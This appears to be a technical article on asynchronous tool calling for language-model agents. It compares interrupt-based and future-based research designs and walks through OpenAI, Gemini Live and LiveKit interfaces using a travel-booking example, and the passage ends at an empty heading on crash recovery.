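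This depends on predicting how long a tool will run. *Capture the lifecycle* found that consecutive waits within one task vary widely, so the last wait is a poor predictor of the next. The tool's name is a better one. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that coding agents list files quickly but take much longer to run tests. Jaiswal and colleagues built a separate predictor for each tool and included the tool's arguments, and over 90 per cent of predictions were within a second of the actual finish.

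A developer who uses a hosted model doesn't make these choices but may notice their effects as unpredictable delays before a response. Asynchronous calling can reduce the problem. In the synchronous version of the travel task, the model's cache exists for 25 seconds and is idle for 14. In the independent asynchronous version, it exists for 11 seconds and is never idle. When the hotel search depends on the flights, the cache exists for 17 seconds and is idle for 6.

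### When to stay synchronous

Compared with parallel calling, background running saves roughly the time the slow job takes or the time the model can spend writing after the call without needing its result, whichever is shorter. The starting delay of every extra response reduces this saving. In the independent travel example, the flight search takes 8 seconds and the model has 8 seconds of other writing to do, so the saving is 8 seconds. When hotels depend on flights, the model has only 7 seconds of other writing, so the saving is 7 seconds.

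If the estimated time saved is close to zero or negative, the tool should stay synchronous, and independent calls should go out in parallel. This is the case for most quick lookups, single calls where the model has nothing else to write while it waits, and tasks where each step needs the previous result. A small saving may not justify the work of managing background jobs, particularly if a faster model is likely to arrive soon.

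The choice doesn't have to be the same for every tool. The travel assistant could run the two long searches asynchronously and then call the weather lookup synchronously. The model would pause for 1 second and write the packing list after getting the forecast. The task would take 12 seconds instead of 11, plus the delay of starting one more response, but the list would include the umbrella from the start.

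## Ways to keep a model working while a tool runs

The savings in the travel example depend on the model being able to keep writing while it waits for results. Researchers have tried two main ways to make this possible. With interrupts, the software inserts each result into the model's context while the model is decoding. With futures, the software answers every call immediately with a placeholder and supplies the real result between responses. Interrupts require the model to track its own unfinished work, which futures leave mostly to the software.

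### Interrupts

Gim and colleagues' AsyncLM relies on a small notation that the model and the software share. One marker opens a tool call and another opens an interrupt. A third opens a trap, with which the model asks the software to pause decoding. For the travel assistant, the process would go as follows:

1. The model writes the flight search as a call labelled `flights`. The software starts the job as soon as the model closes the call.
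2. The model goes straight on to the hotel search and the weather lookup, labelled `hotels` and `forecast`, and then begins the packing list.
3. The forecast comes back during the packing list. The software adds an interrupt to the end of the text so far, containing the label `forecast` and the result. The model has the forecast in its context from the next token onwards, so it can add the umbrella.
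4. When the model has nothing left to write, it produces a trap. The software pauses decoding until the next result arrives.

AsyncLM can interrupt the model with a tool's result in the middle of a sentence, but if the model is writing a call, it queues the result and inserts it once the call is complete. Otherwise, a forecast that arrived while the model was writing the check-in date for the hotel search could end up in the middle of the date.

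The trap is necessary because the usual end-of-response marker is ambiguous here. It could mean either that the model has finished and the software can free its memory, or that the model is waiting for the flight search.

The model chooses the labels, and it can leave one out if it won't need the result. AsyncLM then inserts no interrupt when the job ends. Leaving out the label would be risky for the booking, because the model also relies on interrupts to learn that a job has failed.

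AsyncLM blocks the model from producing the marker that opens an interrupt. The model therefore can't write a fake tool result in the official format, but it can still make up a result, such as a fare, in an ordinary sentence.

Models had not been trained on interruptions of this kind, so Gim and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on simulated ones. They took recorded tool-use tasks and worked out which calls depended on which. They gave each tool a random running time between 1 millisecond and 1 second, and each token a generation time between 5 and 30 milliseconds. The random times kept the models from learning a fixed duration for each tool name. The simulator counted tokens to calculate when each call would finish and inserted the result at that point. Where every remaining call depended on a missing result, it inserted a trap. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received only instructions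 and examples in the prompt.

### AsyncLM's speed and accuracy

The test tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use in areas such as travel booking and file handling. For the harder test, Gim and colleagues joined three unrelated multi-step tasks into one, so the model had other work while a tool ran. With GPT-4o, AsyncLM was up to 5.4 times as fast as sequential calling, and parallel calling was 3.2 times as fast.

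Dividing these figures gives a speedup of about 1.7 over parallel calling. Gim and colleagues claim up to 2.1 in their introduction, but in their results section 2.1 is the speedup over sequential calling, in a simpler test where no call depended on another. Parallel calling was 1.7 times as fast as sequential calling in that test, so the speedup over parallel calling was only about 1.2.

Gim and colleagues also emulated the asynchronous times for GPT-4o, because the model ran on OpenAI's machines, where they couldn't insert anything during decoding. They estimated the times from an average of 5 milliseconds per output token. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they measured the times on their own machine. There, AsyncLM was 2.4 times as fast as sequential calling on the harder test, and parallel calling was 1.6 times as fast.

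The prompts in all the latency tests included the correct answers, because GPT-4o's official score on the benchmark was only 62 per cent and a model that skips or repeats steps would have distorted the timings. The speedups therefore apply to a model that makes the right calls every time.

Gim and colleagues tested accuracy separately, counting a call as correct only if it matched the reference exactly and came in the right order. They also ran the synchronous version in AsyncLM's notation to separate the effect of the notation from the effect of asynchronous calling.

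| Model | Synchronous | Synchronous, in AsyncLM's notation | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.8% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 55.1% | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3B, prompted | 17.0% | 17.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 57.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% |

GPT-4o maintained its accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini lost nearly 14 points, fewer than 2 of them because of the notation. About a quarter of the calls GPT-4o-mini used to get right were now wrong, though Gim and colleagues call the reduction slight. Working asynchronously did not lower the fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy. Its improvement from 57.3 to 66.0 per cent came from the notation, which it had been fine-tuned to use. The fine-tuning examples came from the same pool of tasks as the test examples, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with unfamiliar tools.

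These models all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Later results have shown the same pattern, in which strong models can manage with only a prompt while weak ones need training.

### Interrupts in 2026

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang et al., 2026) extends AsyncLM's interrupts to the user's speech. The agent starts working while the user is still speaking, and each new piece of speech interrupts the model as a tool result does. If the traveller says "find me a hotel in Lisbon" and, a second later, "near the river", the search can already be running when the second part arrives. The agent can then replace the call by writing a new one with the same ID.

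At each step, the model reasons and then calls a tool, pauses or gives its final answer. If it pauses when the user has finished speaking and no call is pending, or gives a final answer before the user has finished, the software returns an error message and the model has to try again. The software also shows the model a list of its active calls each time the model makes a call or receives more input from the user.

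Hooper and colleagues train small models with a clock that counts tokens instead of seconds. They time each tool and convert the delay to tokens using an assumed writing speed. At 50 tokens a second, for example, the result of a 2-second search would arrive after the model had written 100 tokens. If the model pauses, the clock jumps ahead to the next event. AsyncLM was also trained with delays counted in tokens, but the tools' running times were invented.

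With strong cloud models and no training, the method gave speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times, with what Hooper and colleagues call minor accuracy loss. Two trained 3-billion-parameter models had speedups of 1.6 to 2.2 times. Part of the gain comes from starting before the user has finished speaking, so developers whose users type complete requests should expect a smaller speedup.

To use interrupts, developers need control over the software that runs the model, because an interrupt inserts the tool's result during decoding. With a hosted model, they depend on what the provider's interface allows. Cancelling the response and sending a new request is a poor substitute because of the delays, which Gim and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

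### Futures

Feng and colleagues' AsyncFC avoids this problem by working within ordinary tool calling. Where an interface requires an immediate result, it supplies a future.

Before the task starts, AsyncFC rewrites the tool definitions that the model receives. The new definitions state that each tool returns a future, and that each argument can be either an actual value or the identifier of a future. The code behind the tools stays the same. If the developer also provides an example of what a tool returns, AsyncFC can give each field its own future. The immediate answer to a flight search might then look like this:

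```json
{
  "arrival_date": "future_12",
  "fare_eur": "future_13"
}
```

The flight search is still running, but the provider's interface has now received a result for the call. The model can continue with the packing list or use `future_12` as the check-in date in a hotel search.

After each model response, AsyncFC adds a user message with the value of each future that has become available. If the model can't continue without a pending value, it calls `await_future`, a synchronous wait tool.

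Results therefore reach the model later than with interrupts. If the forecast comes back after the first line of a long packing list, the model can't use it until it has finished the list, and then has to add the umbrella as a correction. The delay matters less in work made up of many short responses, such as fixing a bug, where the model issues a command every few seconds.

Feng and colleagues suggest that futures are ideal for actions whose output the model doesn't need at once, such as booking tickets and sending emails. This is questionable for the travel assistant, because a future makes a call look complete, and the model might tell the traveller that the hotel is booked while the booking is still running. If the booking then fails, AsyncFC starts another turn so that the model can recover, but the traveller may already have read the confirmation. A developer could avoid this by keeping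 the booking tool synchronous.

### How well futures work

The strongest evidence comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from open-source Python projects. Feng and colleagues added AsyncFC to SWE-agent, an existing coding agent, and ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol, without adding artificial delays to the tools. AsyncFC was 1.40 times as fast as the unmodified agent, while parallel calling alone was 1.04 times as fast. The agent solved 79.3 per cent of the tasks with AsyncFC and 79.0 per cent without it, a difference of one task.

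Unlike parallel calling, AsyncFC can overlap commands from different responses. The gain on SWE-bench came despite cautious settings, which prevented any other command from running alongside one that ran Python or its tests, in case they touched the same files. Finer-grained settings might save more time.

For the web-search tests, Feng and colleagues joined 100 questions into 50 unrelated pairs, because a single question usually requires one search after another, which leaves little to overlap. They report a speedup of 1.26 times with GPT-4o on these pairs, but a user who asks one question at a time is unlikely to see it. They excluded pairs that became too long for the model's context, which left 31 pairs for the comparison with sequential calling and 29 for the comparison with parallel calling. The time saved over parallel calling was not statistically significant.

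The tools in BFCL's multi-step tasks answered almost instantly, so Feng and colleagues added a delay of 5 seconds to every call for GPT-4o and 10 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took about twice as long to write each response. On 150 tasks, Gemini was 1.17 times as fast with AsyncFC as with parallel calling, and it scored 65.3 per cent instead of 62.0. Most of that speedup would disappear with tools that answer in half a second.

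In another test, the slow tool was a request to a language model. GPT-4o broke questions into parts, sent each part as a tool call, and kept working while it waited for the answers. On 50 paired questions, this was 1.24 times as fast as sequential calling, and accuracy stayed at 75 per cent.

No test showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy. But with 31 pairs of questions, a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed. The SWE-bench result is more reassuring because it is based on 300 tasks. Feng and colleagues think that models can handle futures because they have seen so much code that uses them. That is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and don't test it.

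### Event-driven agents, parallel streams and diffusion

Other designs share the aim of keeping the model active, although most of the evidence for them comes from tasks without pending tool calls.

*Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice agent built around a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states, such as listening or generating. Speech, tool results and other events enter a queue. The software handles them in order of priority and records them in a ledger that becomes the model's context. Each tool call produces two entries, one when the request goes out and another when the response comes back. If a traveller asks about a flight search before the results arrive, the agent can therefore say that the search is still running. The paper includes sample recordings and a qualitative discussion, but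 no benchmark results. Google's Gemini Live API now offers developers similar behaviour in a commercial product.

*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina et al., 2025) runs two streams of text from the same model at once. One contains the model's private thinking and the other contains its answer. Both use the same stored tokens, but in different orders. The answering stream has the thoughts before its own text, as in an ordinary response, while the thinking stream has the answer where an earlier turn of the conversation would be. The models take word order from the distances between tokens, so the software can rearrange the text by changing the newest token's position relative to each block, without processing the old tokens again.

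The answering stream has to stop when it catches up with the thinking. At the end of each paragraph, or after 20 tokens of thinking, the software asks the model whether its thoughts are sufficient to write the next part. If "no" is more likely than "yes" as the next token, the answer pauses. The software then hides the question so that it doesn't disturb the reasoning. When Yakushev and colleagues asked instead whether to pause, the model paused more often, so its answer evidently depends on the wording and is biased towards "yes".

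On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this method cut the time a listener would wait in silence from about 32 minutes to 8 with Qwen3-32B, an open model. Accuracy fell from 53 to 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the model didn't think at all. Smaller models lost more accuracy, often because the answering stream answered too soon. Yakushev and colleagues also added missing details to mathematics problems while the model was solving them, and the model could use those that came early enough. Tool results could be added in the same way, but they didn't test this.

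A follow-up paper, *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), lets developers define any number of such streams and choose what each can read. The method was tested on live video, computer games and system monitoring, without training the models for these tasks. In the monitoring test, the agent read system logs as they arrived and had to spot faults such as memory leaks. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it solved 19 of 34 tasks. An ordinary agent that read the whole log before answering solved 21 but needed more than twice as many steps. When the ordinary agent could answer early, it solved 16 and still needed more steps than the asynchronous one. The asynchronous agent's result depended on a paragraph in the prompt that told the model to ignore unrelated problems. Without that paragraph, the model fell behind the logs and solved fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks.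 The models could also write their own streams, but this ability was "not yet reliable".

The most radical proposal changes how the model generates text. A diffusion language model refines many parts of an incomplete text at once, so in some versions it can still revise its opening sentence late in the process. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (Cao, 2026) proposes connecting tools directly to this process. The software would start a lookup once it detected that the model needed information, before the model had written a complete call. When the result arrived, it could change any part of the draft. The forecast would then alter the packing list without a correction at the end. The design covers only tools that read information, and Cao makes no claims about performance. Cao also acknowledges that current diffusion models have trouble with the exact formats that tool calls require. DLLM-Searcher,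 an existing system, takes a smaller step by decoding the search call first and continuing to reason while the search runs.

| Design | Source | What the model has while a tool runs | When the result arrives | Evidence with tool calls pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncLM | Gim and colleagues | Its own unanswered call | During decoding, but not inside a call | Benchmarks, with emulated times for GPT-4o |
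| Speculative Interaction Agents | Hooper and colleagues | Its unanswered call and a list of active calls | During decoding | Benchmarks |
| AsyncFC | Feng and colleagues | A future | Between responses | Benchmarks, some with added delays or paired tasks |
| Event-driven agent | Ginart and colleagues | A notice that the request has gone out | As an event from the queue | Sample recordings |
| Two streams | Yakushev and colleagues | Its thoughts and its partial answer | During decoding, as late user input does | None; tests cover reasoning and late user input |
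| Diffusion | Cao | A draft it can still revise | During refinement | None |

### Should the model or the software keep track?

Feng and colleagues object to designs such as AsyncLM because they expose unfinished work to the model and then rely on it to determine whether its next call is safe. Suppose the traveller asks the assistant to book a hotel and then adds a night. The change must not reach the hotel before the booking does. In AsyncLM, the model has to recognise this and wait. AsyncFC enforces the order in code. By default, it runs jobs one at a time in the order the model wrote them.

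The best argument for leaving concurrency to software is that it makes the agent's behaviour easier to check. Given the same sequence of calls, AsyncFC applies their changes in the same order every time, whereas a model might wait correctly in one run and not in the next. A developer can also switch to another model without training it. The gain on SWE-bench Lite came from a recent model doing complete tasks, which is better evidence than AsyncLM's emulated times. Leaving concurrency to the model carries a risk, since GPT-4o-mini became much less accurate when it had to handle interrupts without training.

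The argument for having the model handle asynchronous results is that some decisions need judgement that software lacks. A scheduler can hold back a hotel search until a date arrives, but it can't tell that the date makes the rest of the plan pointless. If a flight search finds nothing before Sunday while the model is writing an itinerary that starts on Friday, an interrupt lets a well-trained model drop the itinerary at once. With AsyncFC, the model finishes the response first, so the traveller reads a plan that is already out of date. Voice assistants need the same ability because users change their minds in mid-conversation, and Hooper and colleagues handle both tool results and changes of mind with one mechanism. Training can also remove the accuracy problem, as it did for the fine-tuned Llama model on familiar tools. OpenAI relies on the model to some extent, since its asynchronous setting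 works only with GPT-6 Astra and later models.

In practice, both approaches depend on the software as well as the model. Hooper and colleagues' software tracks which calls depend on which and reminds the model of what is pending. AsyncFC needs a model that recognises a future as a missing value and knows when to wait for it. Feng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, all leading models when they came out. A small model might mistake a placeholder such as `future_13` for an actual fare. Models may also be unable to judge when to wait and when to switch to another task, an ability that the benchmark *AsyncTool* (2026) tests with simulated tool delays.

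The evidence so far favours software management for text-based agents with many tools. Interrupts are more convincing for spoken conversation, where a result that arrives a few seconds late can spoil the exchange. In both cases, software should enforce any required order of actions, because a model that is right 99 times out of 100 would still book some travellers into the wrong hotel.

Testing one capable model on the same set of tasks, first with AsyncFC and then after training on interrupts, could settle much of what remains uncertain. The tools would have their real delays, and the prompt would contain no answers. Some tasks would need to include a tool result that changes what the model should be writing, since interrupts ought to help there. If the trained model finished those tasks sooner, with equal accuracy and no more calls in the wrong order, the training would be worthwhile. If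 AsyncFC did just as well on them, developers would have little reason to ask for specially trained models. Feng and colleagues compared AsyncFC only with synchronous calling, so their results don't show whether training on interrupts works better.

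## Running a background call from start to finish

In OpenAI's asynchronous interface, the model's call stays open with no placeholder for the result, as in AsyncLM, and a result reaches the model only between responses, as in AsyncFC. The application has to record which jobs are running, which call each job answers and which response came last.

### One flight search, step by step

1. As in OpenAI's Paris demonstration, the developer adds `"async": true` to the tool's definition, here that of the flight search.
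2. The application sends the traveller's request. The model's response contains a call that also carries `"async": true`, and it may contain text as well, such as the start of the packing list. The application can show that text at once.
3. The application checks the arguments and saves a row in its registry, a table of the conversation's jobs. The row holds the call ID and the arguments.
4. It starts the job on a separate worker and adds the job's own identifier to the row.
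5. It saves the ID of the model's response. If the traveller asks about visas during the search, the application sends the question as a continuation of that response, and the ID of the model's reply replaces the saved one.
6. When the search ends, the application sends the result in a new request, with the original call ID and the latest response ID.

Suppose the flight call came in response `resp_a` and the answer about visas in `resp_b`. The request in step 6 would then look like this, leaving out the tools and instructions, which the application has to include again:

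```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_b",
  "input": [
    {
      "type": "function_call_output",
      "call_id": "call_f1",
      "output": "{\"cheapest_eur\": 94, \"arrives\": \"2026-11-12\"}"
    }
  ]
}
```

The call ID identifies the search and stays the same, while the response ID changes with each new response. If the application sent `resp_a` here, the conversation would continue from a point before the visa question, and the model would have no record of answering it.

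A search can also end while the model is still writing about visas. `resp_b` is then unfinished, and continuing from `resp_a` would split the conversation in two, so the application should queue the result until the current response ends. If the hotel search finishes in the meantime, both results can go into one request, which avoids the startup delay of an extra response. OpenAI's Paris demonstration needs no queue because it runs a single job and blocks until it finishes.

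### Two searches and a wait

With this procedure alone, the model ends its response when it runs out of independent work, and the application sends results as they come in. That is enough for many assistants. But if the traveller has asked for the cheapest combination of flight and hotel, the model can't use the hotel results without the flight results, and the application can't determine that from the calls.

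A wait tool lets the model name the results it needs. OpenAI doesn't supply one. The developer defines it as an ordinary synchronous function, called `wait_for_tasks` in OpenAI's example, whose only argument is a list of task handles. A task handle is a name that the model gives to a job when it writes the call. Each asynchronous tool needs an extra argument, `task_handle`, to carry it. Since the model writes the handle itself, it can refer to the job straight away, even later in the same response:

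```json
[
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "name": "search_flights",
    "async": true,
    "call_id": "call_f1",
    "arguments": "{\"to\": \"LIS\", \"date\": \"2026-11-12\", \"task_handle\": \"flights_1\"}"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "name": "search_hotels",
    "async": true,
    "call_id": "call_h1",
    "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Lisbon\", \"nights\": 3, \"task_handle\": \"hotels_1\"}"
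  },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "name": "wait_for_tasks",
    "call_id": "call_wait1",
    "arguments": "{\"task_handles\": [\"flights_1\", \"hotels_1\"]}"
  }
]
```

The application registers and starts both searches before it processes the wait. Otherwise it would look up `flights_1` and find nothing. At this point the registry reads:

| Task handle | Call ID | Job | State |
|---|---|---|---|
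| `flights_1` | `call_f1` | Flight search | Running |
| `hotels_1` | `call_h1` | Hotel search | Running |

The wait has its own call ID, `call_wait1`, which the application stores with the two handles. A weather lookup could also be running, but the wait could end before the lookup finished. AsyncLM's trap is cruder because it ends when the next result arrives from any tool.

### Results first, then the status

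When both searches are done, the application sends three outputs in this order:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_f1",
    "output": "{\"task_handle\": \"flights_1\", \"cheapest_eur\": 94}"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_h1",
    "output": "{\"task_handle\": \"hotels_1\", \"cheapest_eur_per_night\": 118}"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
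    "call_id": "call_wait1",
    "output": "{\"status\": \"completed\", \"completed_task_handles\": [\"flights_1\", \"hotels_1\"]}"
  }
]
```

The wait tool returns only a status, and the application returns the fares and room rates as the outputs of the search calls. OpenAI's reason for the order is that the model then has the results when it resumes. The wait is a synchronous call, so the model can't continue until it receives the output. If the application sent that output alone and left the results for a second request, the model would resume with a notice that both searches had finished but no prices in its context. It might then wait again or make up a fare.

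If the wait tool returned the results itself, the original calls would go unanswered unless the application sent every result twice. In its sample description of the tool, OpenAI also tells the model not to wait for results that have already arrived. If the model waits anyway, the application can check the registry and return the status immediately.

The traveller might also send a message during the wait, when the model is paused and can't reply. The developer controls what the wait tool does, so the application can end the wait early by returning a status such as "hotels_1 still running" and include the traveller's message in the same request. The model can then answer and call the wait tool again. A time limit can end the wait with the same status, so that one stuck search doesn't hold up the conversation.

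### Why the model should never reuse a handle

OpenAI advises giving each task a handle that is unique throughout the conversation, even if earlier tasks have finished or the new task repeats a lookup. Suppose the traveller moves the trip from 12 to 19 November, and the model searches again under the handle `flights_1`. The new call has a new call ID, so its result would still reach the right call, but the wait tool identifies tasks by handle. When the model waits for `flights_1`, the application could find the completed first search and return at once. The model would then plan the new trip with fares for the old date.

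The application therefore has to keep completed rows until the conversation ends. OpenAI puts the rule that each handle must be new in the tool's description, but strict mode can't enforce it, because a schema can require a handle but can't check whether it is new. Before starting a job, the application should compare its handle with the registry and, if the handle is already there, return an error with a request for a new one.

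### Asking the traveller a question

A user can take longer to answer a question than any search takes to run. OpenAI suggests treating a question to the user as an asynchronous tool. The model might ask whether the traveller would accept a change of planes in Madrid, and write the packing list while waiting for the answer. The developer defines a function with two arguments, the question and a task handle, and the application displays the question when it receives the call.

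The result of this call is the traveller's answer. An application can easily return a result too early, because the code that displays the question finishes in a few milliseconds and most tools return something when their code finishes. If the application returned "question displayed", it would close the call without an answer, and a wait for that handle would end immediately. When the traveller later replied "no, direct flights only", the application would have no open call for the reply. OpenAI tells developers to leave the question pending in the registry and to send the reply on the original call ID, before sending the status of any wait that depends on it.

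The model's response may end before the traveller replies, in which case the answer starts a new response. If the application lets people dismiss a question or closes it after a time, OpenAI recommends returning an explicit no-answer result so that the model can decide how to proceed. The model might assume the traveller wants direct flights and mention that assumption, but it can't treat the lack of an answer as approval to go ahead with a booking.

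On a screen, each question can have its own reply box, so the application can tell an answer from a new request. In a spoken conversation, the agent has to ask when nobody is talking. *Async tools*, a guide to background tools in LiveKit's voice-agent framework, describes a function for this called `ctx.foreground()`. In its example, the tool's code needs the user's email address partway through a booking. The framework first plays any reply that the tool has queued and waits for silence. It then blocks other speech by the agent until the exchange is over. Without this, the agent could ask for the email address and then announce a weather forecast before the user had replied.

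### Where OpenAI's interface can't be used

Asynchronous calls require GPT-6 Astra or a later model, and they work only for tools that the application runs and the model calls directly. OpenAI also says developers shouldn't combine asynchronous tools with parallel tool calls in multi-agent mode. A developer who wants several agents to plan the trip therefore has to choose between asynchronous tools and parallel calls, depending on how much the model can write while the searches run.

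The feature dates only from September 2026, so a developer should check the compatibility list again before building around any of these limits.

### When to speak a late result

The timing of a result matters most in speech. Suppose the traveller asks Gemini Live for flights to Lisbon and, while the search runs, asks what the weather is like there in November. The model is halfway through its answer when the fares come back. Google lets the application choose what happens next by setting a `scheduling` field on the result:

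```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "scheduling": "WHEN_IDLE",
  "response": { "cheapest_eur": 94 }
}
```

With `INTERRUPT`, the model stops talking about the weather and gives the fares. In Google's example, it skips the interrupted answer, so the traveller would have to ask about the weather again. AsyncLM's interrupts, by contrast, add a result to the context without cutting the model off. With `WHEN_IDLE`, the default, the model finishes talking about the weather and then gives the fares. With `SILENT`, the fares enter the context, but the model doesn't mention them until the traveller asks whether it has found any flights.

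`WHEN_IDLE` is the best choice for the flight search because a fare of 94 euros is still useful ten seconds later. The application sets the policy on the result, not the tool, so it can read the result before choosing. `INTERRUPT` makes sense if a search shows that the airline has cancelled a flight the traveller is about to leave home for, and Google recommends keeping it for critical alerts like this. `SILENT` suits results that matter only to the model, such as confirmation that the application has saved the traveller's seat preference.

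Google warns that the model may occasionally narrate a silent result anyway. It suggests either forbidding this in the model's instructions or never sending the result. Withholding the result is unsuitable for anything the traveller might ask about later, because the model won't know the outcome.

Several results can also make the agent repetitive. If the flight, hotel and weather results each arrive with `WHEN_IDLE`, the model makes three announcements. Google advises sending all but the last as `SILENT` and the last as `WHEN_IDLE`, or holding them all and sending them together. Either way, the application needs a registry to track which job is last. It also has to treat a failure as a result. Otherwise, if the last search never returned, the traveller would hear nothing about the two that succeeded.

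A short tool can also cause problems when its result arrives quickly. The result can interrupt speech that has barely started and leave an empty turn in the conversation's history, according to the documentation for Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents. In a LiveKit forum thread, *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a developer described an agent that often spoke a second time after saving a user's profile. One suggestion in reply was to switch to a Gemini model that waits for its tools to finish. These problems are another reason to keep quick lookups synchronous where the model allows it.

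### Which Gemini models support these policies

Support has changed from one model to the next. The table combines information from Google's *Live API capabilities guide* and the 2 December 2026 release note for Gemini 4 Live in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Model | Can the model continue during a call? | Delivery policies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live | Yes, with thinking set to low, medium or high | The release note doesn't mention them |
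| Gemini 3.8 Live | Yes, by default; the developer can make a tool blocking | All three |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Yes, always; blocking isn't available | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview | No | None |

If an application sends the `scheduling` field to the preview version of Extended Thinking, the session closes with an error. Gemini 4 Live also has background reasoning, so it's worth testing the field there before relying on it. On Extended Thinking, the application can approximate `WHEN_IDLE` by holding a result back until the session's `interaction_status` is `IDLE`. The older `turnComplete` signal isn't enough there, because the model may still be reasoning after it finishes a turn.

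Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* says the new model acknowledges a request right away and keeps talking while it works through several tool calls. Google reports that the model scored 79.6 per cent on Tau Voice v2, a benchmark for voice agents, up from 65.1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Live. That comparison covers the whole model at its highest thinking level, so asynchronous calling may account for little of the gain.

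The default has also changed from synchronous to asynchronous calling. In the spring of 2026, Google's *Tool use with Live API* described function calls as sequential unless the developer marked a tool `NON_BLOCKING`. Gemini 2.5 Flash Live supported that setting, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, ran tools only synchronously. On 15 September, Google (2026) released Gemini 3.8 Live with asynchronous calling as the default.

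The reversal is dangerous for tools with side effects. A booking tool with no `behavior` setting used to pause the conversation until the booking was done. With the same definition, Gemini 3.8 Live can keep talking and might confirm a booking that later fails. The same thing happens if a framework drops the setting before it reaches Google. Google now advises marking payments and bookings `BLOCKING`, although its examples of the three policies run a flight booking in the background. Extended Thinking has no blocking mode, so Gemini 3.8 Live is the better choice for bookings that need this protection.

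Applications also have to handle discarded calls. According to Google, when the user interrupts the model, the server discards pending calls and sends the application their IDs. In Google's examples of background calls, the user asks another question without losing the call, so not every remark causes the server to discard calls. The application should still listen for the message containing the IDs and mark those calls in its registry. The job itself may still be running, so a booking could go through even after its call is discarded.

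### Voice delivery with OpenAI and LiveKit

OpenAI's Realtime API has no setting equivalent to `scheduling`, but a developer can build all three policies because adding a result and requesting a response are separate events. If the application only adds the flight result, the model does not announce it. If the application waits for the current response to finish and then requests another, the traveller hears the fares at the next pause. To interrupt, the application cancels the current response and stops any queued audio before requesting a new response. The extra work gives the developer finer control. For example, the application could wait for a two-second pause, or drop the announcement if the traveller has already changed the destination.

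Google's policies and OpenAI's events help only once there is a result to deliver. A traveller who hears nothing for 20 seconds is likely to say "hello?", and Google warns that such prompts can cause the model to issue the same call twice. Google suggests that as soon as the call arrives, the application send the model a text message asking it to repeat a sentence such as "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait."

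In LiveKit, a tool's own code reports its progress. A flight search, for example, can call `ctx.update()` with a short message when it starts and another when it has found some options. Each message goes into the model's context, and the model rephrases it for the user. The first update also turns the tool into a background job. The agent waits for this update so that the user hears an acknowledgement at once, and a tool that never sends one behaves like a synchronous tool. LiveKit holds later updates and the final result until the agent is idle.

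For long silences, LiveKit also offers filler speech, which plays a fixed line such as "Still searching, hang on a sec" after, for example, five seconds of quiet. The line bypasses the model and doesn't enter its context. This is sensible because the model needs information such as "three flights found" but not the filler.

Progress reports can mislead the traveller if the model embellishes them. For example, a model given the update "Searching flights to Lisbon" might add a promise of a cheap flight. LiveKit lets developers change the instruction that accompanies each update, and its sample wording tells the model not to summarise results that aren't in the message. A separate instruction applies when the conversation contains messages newer than the update, because the agent may already have covered the point.

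The active agent can also change before a result comes back. If the travel assistant hands the conversation to a billing agent during the flight search, LiveKit by default drops any updates still pending from the first agent's tools. If the developer puts the search in an `AsyncToolset` that belongs to the session, the result instead goes to whichever agent is active when the search ends.

### Jobs that take hours

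Now suppose the traveller is booking for a group of 12, and the airline takes three hours to price group fares by hand. The traveller will close the browser long before the fare is ready, and the application may restart. The fare has to go from the airline to the application and then from the application to the model, and OpenAI's asynchronous interface covers only the second step.

For the first part, the application can poll the airline's system, checking at intervals whether the fare is ready. Polling every 5 seconds for three hours takes 2,160 requests. If the application doubles the interval each time up to a limit of 5 minutes, it needs about 41, and it receives the fare at most 5 minutes late. The application should poll in ordinary code and not through the model. With a 50,000-token context, each check by the model would cost at least 5 cents at GPT-6 Astra's cached price, so checking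 every 5 seconds would cost at least $108.

The alternative to polling is a webhook, an address where the application accepts messages from other services. The airline's system sends one request there when the fare is ready. In May 2026, Google introduced webhooks to replace polling for its batch interface and other long-running operations. Those webhooks report on work that Google is doing, so the airline has to send the notification about the group fare.

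Webhooks are faster than polling and need fewer requests, but the application must have a public address and check that each message is genuine. A message can get lost if the application is down when it arrives, and many services resend a message if they receive no acknowledgement. A three-hour job is best handled with a webhook for speed, plus a poll about every half hour in case the message is lost. The code that receives the message should save the result, acknowledge the message and leave delivery to the queue described earlier. A webhook from the airline will carry the airline's own reference instead of the model's call ID, so the registry has to hold both.

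The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced tasks as an experimental feature for long-running work. The client asks the server to run a tool call as a task. The server immediately replies with a task ID, a status and how long it will keep the task, and it can suggest how often to check. The client polls until the task is completed, failed or cancelled, then fetches the result if there is one. The status can also be "input_required", meaning the server needs more information to continue. Since the feature started as an experiment, a developer should check that the client library and the server support the same version of it.

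To keep an OpenAI model working while a task runs, the developer can put the task behind an asynchronous function, since a task doesn't do this by itself. The model calls `request_group_fare`, and the application starts the task on the airline's server, records the task ID next to the call ID and polls the server. When the task completes, the application returns its result on the original call. If the task needs input, the application can ask the traveller directly.

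### Expiry and recovery after a crash

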